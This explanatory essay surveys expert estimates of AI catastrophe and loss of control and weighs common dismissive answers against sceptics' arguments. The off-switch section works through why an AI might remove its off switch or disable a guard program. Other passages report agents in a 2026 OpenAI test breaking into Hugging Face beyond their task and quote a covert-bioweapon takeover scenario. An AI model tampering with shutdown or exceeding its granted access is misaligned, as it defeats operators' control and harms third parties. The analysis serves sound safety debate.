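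For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Experts did this once for a future in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a future in which they adopt "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. The mean probabilities of catastrophic harm for five of the risks were as follows:

| Kind of risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
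|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The figure of about 17% is inferred from Saeri and colleagues' report that safeguards lowered the estimate for AI pursuing its own goals by eight percentage points, to 9%.

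None of these numbers is an estimate of extinction. The team classed harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, says that the collapse of privacy or of democratic norms across a civilisation also counted. A severe hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. An AI agent that shut down several large banks for a week might pass the threshold without killing anyone, even if engineers then switched it off. The team first planned a $10 billion threshold but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

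Estimates depend heavily on the threshold used. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. Those tournaments had different participants, so the definition doesn't explain the whole gap, but the two sets of estimates are for different events and aren't directly comparable.

The category with the highest figure, "dangerous capabilities", doesn't measure loss of control either. It covers skills such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from criminals, an accident or a system with the wrong goals. The category for AI pursuing its own goals is much closer, because it includes systems that deceive people, seek power or copy themselves in ways their designers didn't intend. But it also includes systems that do expensive damage by following a badly specified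 goal, even if they never resist correction. The experts' 17% is best read as the chance of a very costly alignment failure by 2030.

The panel seems to have used the top of the scale rather freely. Even with safeguards, the mean probability of catastrophe was above 5% for all 24 risks, including the risk that AI works less well for some groups than for others. Experts who have to spread 100 points over five boxes may leave a few in each box out of caution. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm weren't equivalent, so "catastrophic" may have been easier to reach for privacy than for deaths.

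Combining the estimates would also be a mistake. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks were estimated to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. But they overlap, since the same cyberattack could count under several headings, and the researchers never asked for a combined probability.

The study also shows that a single panel's top concerns can differ from its probability estimates. The 272 experts could each choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and AI pursuing its own goals didn't reach the top five. Excessive reliance on AI was the eighth most common choice but ranked only twentieth by expected severity. Part of this difference is because experts gave probabilities only for risks on which they claimed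 expertise, while all of them could choose top concerns.

Saeri and colleagues sought specialists in AI risk rather than a sample of AI researchers. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Some experts came through an open form where people could nominate themselves. The team acknowledges that this panel may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

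The panel still disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes, which the mean of 17% does not show. On AI pursuing its own goals, one member doubted that any tool was yet advanced enough to create goals for itself. Another expected severe misalignment to remain probable even with safeguards, because developers were building complex models so fast.

### Asking people who work on existential risk

Selection by interest is even stronger in surveys of people who work on existential risk for a living. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers shared, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median in Grace's survey.

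We should expect a high figure from such a group, since people who think the risk is tiny seldom make a career of working on it. Some of the difference may also come from these people knowing more about the subject, and the survey can't separate the two effects. It shows what leading people in this field believe, and quoting it as the opinion of "AI experts" would be misleading.

The question also didn't mention AI. One respondent's estimate came mostly from indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Reporting the result as "AI safety leaders see a 25% chance of AI killing everyone" would therefore misstate both the cause and the outcome.

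Given these estimates, the attendees' opinions about where resources should go are surprising. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources. The attendees were much keener on preventing people from using AI to seize power, which averaged +0.78. Only 15% named technical safety research among the areas that most needed significantly more resources.

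Attendees could have given these answers and still been worried about misaligned AI. The organisers had asked where additional effort should go, and a very serious problem can already have a large share of a small field's staff. Some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more resources for one problem meant fewer for another. Several popular memos at the summit had also argued for more work on human takeover, and some people read them before answering. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards less.

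### Signatures on open letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed. It called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

Like Grace's survey, the signatures show that some people in the field worried about extinction, but they don't show how common the worry was. Many researchers probably never saw the statement, and nobody knows how many read it and decided not to sign, or why. Some may have thought the risk negligible, while others may have shared the concern but disliked the comparison with nuclear war or not wanted their names next to those of company executives.

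A signature also doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could easily think the risk deserves as much attention as pandemics, and others who put it at 50% might have refused to sign because the statement didn't propose any policy.

The open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is better evidence of support for action. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed at first, and by September the letter had roughly 1,400 signatures. These employees are hard to describe as outsiders who don't understand the technology, and many signed even though their income depends on companies that the proposal could slow down.

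The share of staff that the 1,400 signatories represent depends on which employees one counts. If the companies had 10,000 employees in total, the signatories would make up 14% of them. With 50,000 employees, the share would be under 3%. For a company like Google, one could count everyone, including the people who sell advertising, or only those who build AI models. The narrower count is more relevant to what developers think, but it makes sense only if the signatories also built AI models.

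Even the exact share of employees who signed would be only a minimum for the share who supported the letter. Some who agreed with it may have feared for their careers or disliked one of its sentences. An employee whose whole team had signed could also have felt pressure to sign. The rise of about 300 signatures might mean that more employees became worried as details of the July break-ins came out, or just that more had heard of the letter. Since the letter was about pacing, an employee could have signed it out of concern about unemployment or an arms race with China, without expecting anyone to lose control of AI.

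### What is known about company staff

A random sample of employees would be much better evidence than a list of signatures. The large surveys of researchers come closest, because they include people who work in industry. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk in the UCL survey was about the same in industry as in universities, as was the median in Grace's survey. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and that 7% of them were most worried about hype, compared with 4% elsewhere.

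But "industry" in these surveys includes every kind of firm that employs AI researchers, many of which don't build the most advanced models. The results may not apply to the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic, who see those models first and chose to join companies whose leaders have talked about the risk of extinction for years.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including some from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about the prospect of AI automating AI research. Long interviews can bring out reasons that a questionnaire would miss. But 25 people from at least seven companies and universities are far too few to show what share of any company's staff holds a given opinion. The Delphi panel had even fewer company insiders, with nine members who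 said they worked at a frontier AI company.

To get a reliable figure, researchers would need a full staff list, which only the companies can provide, and employees would have to trust that their managers couldn't trace their answers. The researchers would also have to ask separately how likely employees think loss of control is, what worries them most and which policies they support. The answers might well differ from those in the existing studies, which all took place before the break-ins of July 2026.

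## Common dismissive answers and whether they meet the question

Researchers have time to think when they answer surveys, but journalists and politicians who ask about loss of control usually get a sentence or two, and many of those answers have hardly changed in a decade. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts more than thirty such objections into six groups. "Priorities" objections put other problems first. "Technical" objections hold that dangerous AI is impossible or easy to control, and "biased" objections are mostly about the field's reputation or the people who worry about AI. Many people who raise "AI safety" and "ethical" objections accept that AI could be dangerous, but think that nobody can make it safe or that smarter beings deserve to win. The sixth group is miscellaneous.

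Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, answers most objections in a few lines and mixes careful arguments with throwaway remarks. His list of objections is therefore more useful for learning what people say than for judging whether they are right.

### It is too far off

The best-known priorities objection comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* in early 2015, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but neither was worth working on yet. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes a one-line version about "killer robots" that he gave at a conference a year later.

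Ng also defended his view in the 2015 interview by arguing that human-level AI would need significantly different methods. He said translation programs had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people. The best argument for his view is that nobody can design safety measures for a machine without knowing how it will work. Bengio once assumed the same, and Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 for a similar reason.

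Russell replies that the right time to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. If making it safe takes thirty years, the work should have begun in 2017, two years after Ng's interview. Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is false, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending huge sums on more capable AI. He instead compares AI development to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

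Ng also answered a slightly different question from the one the reporter asked. The reporter asked whether AI might make mischief in society, if not cause extinction, and Ng replied that most people he talked to didn't think the field was on a path to sentience. But a machine can pursue the wrong goal without being conscious or evil. When the reporter asked whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years, Ng talked about translation, and the reporter pointed out that he hadn't answered.

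The argument for delaying safety work until superintelligence is closer is much weaker in 2026, because researchers can now run safety experiments on capable models. Someone can still believe that superintelligence is many decades away, but to justify waiting, they would also have to say how long they think the preparation will take.

### AI is only a tool

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate panel that people should think of GPT-4, his company's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature". He added that people have a great deal of control over how they use it (*Senate Hearing 118-037*).

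The answer that AI is only a tool was a fair description of GPT-4 in 2023, which mostly produced text when asked and otherwise did nothing. Some sceptics go further and argue that developers can keep AI that way by building assistants for particular jobs instead of independent agents. Such an assistant could still give bad advice, but a person would have to act on it, as a driver does with a route from a satellite navigation system.

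The line between a tool and an agent is fuzzy, as Yampolskiy points out, and a product can cross it gradually. A company might let its navigation system book a hotel, then pay for it, and then drive the car. Customers would welcome each step, and the company would never have to decide to build an independent agent. Russell's argument applies to any system that selects actions to achieve an objective, whatever people call it.

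Companies now sell agents in large numbers, and *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) mentions reports of agents going rogue at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In September 2026 Nvidia itself released a platform meant to stop agents from exceeding the authority people give them. A hammer doesn't need such a safeguard because it can't act on its own. Calling AI a tool is still a reasonable answer about software with the same limit, but the question about loss of control is about agents, which can act on their own.

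### We can always switch it off

Russell says that perhaps the most common response among AI researchers is that we can just switch the machine off, though he doesn't name anyone who gave it. Turing was less confident when he mentioned turning off the power in 1951. He said that even if that kept machines in a subservient position, people should feel greatly humbled as a species.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, made a related argument in a post that Yampolskiy quotes. He described a coffee-fetching robot that works out how to stop people from turning it off. He thought engineers would have to be extremely talented to build it and "extremely stupid and careless" to leave out the obvious safeguards. Everyday experience offers plenty of support for this view, since people own the computers and power stations, and operators routinely stop faulty programs.

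Yampolskiy replies that computer viruses are already a very simple kind of hostile AI, and nobody can just turn those off. Unplugging one computer doesn't help when copies are running on thousands of other people's machines. Russell's reply is about motive, and a small calculation shows how it works.

Suppose a system assigns a value of 100 to finishing its task and no value to anything else. It has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. If the system leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72. If it removes the switch, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 = 90. It therefore has a reason to remove the switch as long as the effort, delay and risk of failure reduce that value by less than 18. This calculation assumes no fear of death or wish to survive.

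The system also has more motive to remove the switch when the operators are more likely to need and use it. Removing the switch gains the system only 0.9 if the chance of shutdown is 1%, but 45 if the chance is 50%, perhaps because the operators have become suspicious.

A sceptic can use the same numbers to argue that monitoring would remove the motive to tamper. Suppose a separate program guards the switch, and the operators shut the system down for good if they catch it tampering. If the guard catches 30% of attempts, tampering is worth 0.7 × 90 = 63, which is less than the 72 from leaving the switch alone. Any detection rate above 20% would remove the motive. This is a good argument for monitoring, although a more capable system would probably be harder to catch and might also be able to disable the guard.

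The sceptic can also say that real systems don't have to maximise anything in this way. Developers train a language model on text and feedback, not by giving it a table of values to multiply. It might leave its off switch alone because its training never made tampering likely. The sceptic is right about this, and the calculation describes an idealised agent. But if developers reward a system for finishing tasks, they may also reward it for getting around interruptions, whether or not it calculates anything.

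Russell himself helped develop a more hopeful answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that a robot has no reason to keep its off switch if it treats a human pressing it as a random event, like a lightning strike, as the calculation above does. In the paper's game, the robot instead tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

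Suppose a robot estimates an 80% chance that its plan is worth 100 to a human and a 20% chance that it is worth −200. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. Switching itself off is worth 0. Asking first is worth 80, because a human with good judgment will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. The robot therefore does best by asking first and leaving its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always judges correctly, asking is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

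People make mistakes, however, and the result depends on how many. The table uses the same two payoffs and assumes that the human is equally likely to misjudge a good plan and a bad one:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Human's error rate | Value of asking | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 80 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 32 | 40 |
| 99% | 0% | 99 | 97 |
| 99% | 5% | 94 | 97 |

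A robot that is 80% confident should keep asking unless the human is wrong more than a third of the time. At 99% confidence, it should act alone if the human is wrong just over 2% of the time. Sometimes we would want a robot to act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and mistaken would ignore an adult for the same reason.

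*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out what the robot would choose under any pattern of beliefs and human errors, because the original assumptions about both were typically unrealistic. Both versions assume that designers have given the robot the goal of serving the human, but Russell's original worry was that they would get the goal wrong. The human must also be able to tell good plans from bad ones, which may be very hard if the robot is much more intelligent. So the off-switch game describes a way to build machines that accept correction, but it gives no assurance that existing machines will.

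In 2026, many of the people talking about off switches are worried about AI. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports renewed calls for kill switches, including one from the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wants Congress to pass an AI Kill Switch Act. Nvidia's new platform includes a monitor that runs on separate processors, outside the agent's software, and the company says it can stop a straying agent in milliseconds. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped the July break-in at Hugging Face, but Nvidia has an interest in promoting its own product. These efforts take the idea of an off switch more seriously than the usual answer that people can just turn AI off, because they treat a reliable switch as something people still have to build.

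### It is science fiction

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a panel of experts to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel was sceptical of what it called the "radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". In July 2026 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told Axios that policymakers shouldn't let "science fiction" drive AI policy, and that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". By September he was calling such fears a "distraction" with no grounding in science (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

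One sensible complaint is about evidence. Films have given most people a picture of armed robots, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. Predictions that the world will end by a certain year also have very little evidence behind them.

We can't tell whether an idea is true from where it first appeared. Turing referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, a Victorian novel by Samuel Butler, when he said that machines would take control, and novelists wrote about trips to the Moon long before anyone went there. Yampolskiy suspects that many researchers dislike *The Terminator* and so associate any mention of AI risk with Hollywood. Russell found an example in a major report by the AI100 organisation, which said that "unlike in the movies" superhuman robots were not on the horizon and were probably impossible. The report gave no arguments or evidence for this. Russell compared it to leading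 cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

Huang's full position is more careful than his slogans. He calls safety "paramount" and says that companies should go as fast as they can, "but not faster than we should". Nvidia released its platform for controlling agents about two months after his "science fiction" remark. He could consistently believe that agents will sometimes escape their limits and that these escapes will never threaten humanity. To defend that view, he would need to explain why the escapes will stay small as the agents become more capable, which his "science fiction" remark doesn't do.

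### They are just doomers

People who worry about AI have been called insulting names for years. Yampolskiy's examples include "luddite", "fearmongers", "technophobic" and "AI weenies". Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared the fear of "killer robots" to that of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. More recently the usual word has been "doomer", which Dietterich used when he complained about the questions in Grace's survey.

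It is sometimes fair to ask who is making an argument. Most of us can't check a technical argument ourselves, so it is reasonable to consider whether the person making it knows the subject and still responds to evidence.

The label "doomer" is too broad to help much, because it can cover both a researcher who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe and Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99.99%. Russell argues that it is hard to call Turing, Wiener or Good unqualified to discuss AI, and that nobody accuses nuclear engineers of Luddism when they say a fission reaction needs to be under control.

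People who worry about AI risk use labels too. Yampolskiy calls some of his opponents "AI risk deniers", by analogy with climate change denial, and defines denial as unwarranted doubt about a scientific consensus. Expert estimates of the risk vary far too much for that comparison to hold. He does say that self-described sceptics are smart and ethical, and that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about AI that doesn't exist yet.

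By 2026 it was difficult to call the people warning about AI enemies of technology, since several of them ran leading AI companies. Some critics accused them of dishonesty instead. In September President Trump posted that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", and ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he called himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. A hoax requires people who know their story is false, which is implausible in the case of Bengio, who spent most of his career unworried. Trump's claim to be a guardrail touches on the question of control, but it doesn't explain how one person would stop a system that was already working against its operators.

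### Calculators didn't take over

Before 2019, Russell came across two arguments from history, made by people he doesn't name. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world. The other was that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. He included both in his collection of remarks that hardly need refuting. Yampolskiy lists a similar argument, that AI has existed for 65 years without destroying humanity.

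A better argument behind these remarks is that people have often feared new machines and the worst predictions have usually been wrong, which should make us somewhat less worried about the next machine. Huang made a version of this argument at a G20 event in September 2026, when he compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced.

The calculator comparison fails because a calculator only does arithmetic, while the worry is about machines that can make plans and act on them better than people. The record of past machines tells us little for a similar reason, because none of them was more capable than humans at nearly everything.

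Even if all 65 years of AI were relevant, they would be too few to rule out a catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened when nothing else is known about it. After 65 years without a catastrophe, it gives a 1 in 67 chance of one in the next year and about a 13% chance in the next ten years. These figures show that a record this short is compatible with a substantial risk, but they aren't serious estimates of the danger from AI, because we know much more than the rule assumes.

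The comparison with cars is more useful, but engineers made cars safer partly by studying crashes, and each crash left nearly everyone alive to learn from it. Engineers could learn from small AI failures in the same way, but they might not get a second attempt after an irreversible one. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the safety culture of advanced societies will deal with the serious risks. Russell replies that a safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong, so it can't be a reason for them to stop doing so.

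### Changing the subject

Some speakers change the subject and give no argument about loss of control. In a public exchange with Elon Musk that Russell quotes, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Ng has often changed the subject to employment. In 2017 he said that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

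Ng's claim that job losses deserve more attention is about priorities. He may be right, since time and money are limited and the harm is easier to foresee, but he doesn't say whether people could lose control of AI, only that he thinks it is a long way off. Zuckerberg's reply is weaker, because a person can want safer cars and still ask whether the software will obey its operators. Russell adds that people won't get the benefits of AI if its developers fail to deal with the risks.

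One example is the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, where Altman called GPT-4 a tool. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, read out Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, said that this was his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

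Altman said he expected AI to affect jobs significantly, in ways that were difficult to predict. He said that GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs", and was optimistic about the work that would replace what was lost. He didn't correct the senator for taking his warning about a threat to humanity's existence to be about jobs, although unemployment is plainly not such a threat. The next witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, also talked about jobs.

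Gary Marcus, a professor who was also testifying, then told the senators that he didn't think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He still didn't mention extinction or loss of control.

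Blumenthal was partly to blame, since he suggested jobs as the topic and Altman accepted it. Altman wasn't hiding his opinion in general, as he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk two weeks later. But on the day, senators who had just heard his starkest warning got an answer about employment, and he gave even a vague description of the danger only after another witness, Marcus, spoke up. News reports differed according to which answer they used. Capelouto (2023) began with Altman's prediction that GPT-4 would automate away some jobs, while CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* put "go quite wrong" in its headline, a phrase from his later answer.

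## Why some informed experts remain unconvinced

Some people who think the risk is low give reasons that address the question. Many of them accept a good part of the case for concern, and several want tighter regulation of AI companies. They disagree with Hinton or Amodei about a particular step in the argument, which makes their reasons easier to check than a slogan. Some of those reasons depend on what AI couldn't do in 2023 or 2025, so newer systems have tested them.

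### Doubts that current methods lead to superintelligence

Yann LeCun has argued for years that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are the wrong kind of machine for human-level intelligence. These models first learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes a 2023 paper in which LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would "never approximate human intelligence", however long it was trained. They argued that AI should learn from the world itself instead of from what people say about it. A toddler who pushes a cup off a table, for example, learns something about falling that no description can fully replace. In 2024 LeCun said that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades" and wouldn't arrive as a single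 event.

Many other researchers had similar doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported in March 2025 that 76% of the 475 researchers it surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport answered the extinction warnings from Anthropic staff in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build superintelligence, because nobody knows how to make it or even whether it is possible, and bigger language models won't be nearly enough. The companies reply that their models will do the missing research by programming better versions of themselves. Newport calls this a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people skip the technical details. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford,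 argues in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, that self-improvement also runs into limits. A programmer might cut a browser's loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth of a second, but no browser can fetch a page before the user asks for it.

LeCun and Browning may well have been right about language alone, but developers also train the leading models of 2026 on images and let them practise by trial and error on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result. The AAAI question was similarly limited to current methods, so a researcher could doubt that they are enough and still expect someone to find what is missing within five years. Kaplan's browser became a hundred times faster before it neared its limit, and he gives no reason to think that the limit for intelligence is close to the human level.

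The claims about what AI can't do have held up worst. In July 2025 Brookings saw no sign of the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023, and it listed long-term planning and generalising beyond the training data among AI's weaknesses. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts a system into unfamiliar environments that it has to work out for itself. Humans could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Brookings also repeated a suggestion from Apple researchers that "reasoning" models don't really reason, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that AI has proved famous conjectures in mathematics.

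When a commenter on Newport's post cited progress on ARC-AGI-3, another replied that benchmarks are self-contained exercises, not measures of raw intelligence. This caution is reasonable, because a perfect score on one test isn't superintelligence and tells us little about learning on the job or working in the physical world. But sceptics who think that many key innovations are still missing should now name some tasks that AI won't manage without them, so that others can watch for those tasks.

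Newport blames the companies' obsession with superintelligence for the July break-in at Hugging Face, and compares OpenAI's experiment to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping none of them crashes. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, which would be cyber mayhem on a much larger scale and wouldn't require superintelligence. So even if Newport is right about what the companies can build, his argument rules out only the most extreme scenarios.

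### AI as a technology like others

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case that depends much less on AI staying weak. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

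Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from how quickly people put it to use. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. The two researchers expect AI to spread through hospitals, courts and offices at a similarly gradual pace, which would leave time to notice problems and write rules.

They also distinguish capability from power. An AI system might be brilliant and still have no money, legal authority or access to the electricity grid unless somebody provides them. Companies usually test a system's reliability on small jobs before trusting it with important ones, so a system that pursued its goals recklessly should fail while the stakes are still low. Auditors, monitoring programs and automatic circuit breakers can limit the damage. The security rule of "least privilege", which gives a program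 only the access its task requires, can also help limit it. None of these measures requires the AI to share human values, so they could work even if alignment research fails.

There is good evidence for slow adoption. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that, before GPT-5's release in 2025, under 1% of ChatGPT's free users and under 7% of its paying users used its reasoning models on a given day, figures Narayanan draws from Altman's statements. Narayanan doesn't expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, to be an exception. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still couldn't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, not even a translator's.

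In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) complained about some of their new supporters. Interest in their earlier essay had surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, and they thought it strange that one product could change anyone's mind about the long-term path of AI. Their position is consistent, but it makes their thesis awkward to test, because a strong model would not be evidence against it either. Readers may have to wait many years to find out whether it is wrong.

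A hospital's caution also gives little protection against a danger that begins inside an AI company. Developers can use a new model on the day they finish it, and they don't need anyone's permission to have it work on the next one. In the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test at OpenAI, the agents took access that Hugging Face had not chosen to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that AI has to earn power gradually applies to power that people grant, but much less to power that a system can steal.

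Other details of the break-in support them. People had disabled safeguards, which suggests that ordinary care could have prevented the intrusion. Hugging Face detected it, and both companies then patched the flaws. This is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a society to cope with a risky technology. The incident doesn't show whether the same response would work against a more capable intruder.

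Kaplan sees the same incident as proof of obedience, because the model finished its assigned task, reported the results and showed no sign of wanting freedom for its own sake. He wrote this the day after the news broke, and Amodei later said the agents had also attacked targets unrelated to their task. Even on Kaplan's version, the incident fits Russell's argument quite well, since the agents pursued the goal people had given them by means nobody wanted. Kaplan would call such behaviour a "bug", but bugs in systems that can break into other companies are a large part of what worries people about alignment.

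Critics have also questioned how normal this future would be. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan imagines chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of their big decisions. If that happened everywhere, people could lose much of their influence without any AI system resisting them. Another critique, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the thesis is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be true, but it isn't a reason to reject the thesis, just as the label "science fiction" isn't a reason to reject Russell's.

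Paul Christiano's change of mind is more interesting because he had accepted part of the sceptics' case. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a safety researcher who long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026, citing recent progress, he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One person's reversal doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but it shows that an informed person who expected gradual progress can come to think it has become too fast.

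### Whether AI could kill everyone

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, the professor who had pressed Altman at the 2023 Senate hearing, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that Cooper needn't worry about that. Marcus doubts that machines want to take over and says they aren't superintelligent yet. But even if they wanted to, were superintelligent and couldn't be unplugged, he argues, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence lead to the death of every human being. He has never seen anyone do so with any sophistication. He thinks that people who predict extinction are imagining a war between humans and machines without knowing how wars work.

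Marcus is right that killing everyone would be extraordinarily difficult. People live on every continent and on thousands of islands, and some are always at sea. A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany.

Some people have tried to describe how AI could cause human extinction. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them later and sends drones after the survivors. This is the kind of story Marcus asked for, but it isn't strong evidence, because every step has to succeed and nobody can yet test most of them. Marcus thinks the best attempt so far is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate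 Soares, but he still found its account of the extinction itself weak.

A common reply is that nobody can predict the moves of a much stronger opponent. An amateur playing Go against AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, couldn't say how it would win but would be foolish to bet against it. One weakness of this comparison is that in Go the stronger player usually has a winning move, whereas there may be no practical way to kill everyone, however intelligent the AI. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open: whether a misaligned AI would succeed, how hard alignment is, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

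Marcus's argument is about extinction, but much of what people mean by loss of control is less severe, and he doesn't dispute the lesser dangers. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he sees cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks. According to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026), he predicted in October that AI would cost lives and said that letting companies police themselves wasn't enough. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling Coxon's account of how the laboratories think "disconcerting (and plausible)", though he disagreed about the timing. A survey that asked only about extinction would make him look far less worried than he is.

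### Danger from people who stay in control

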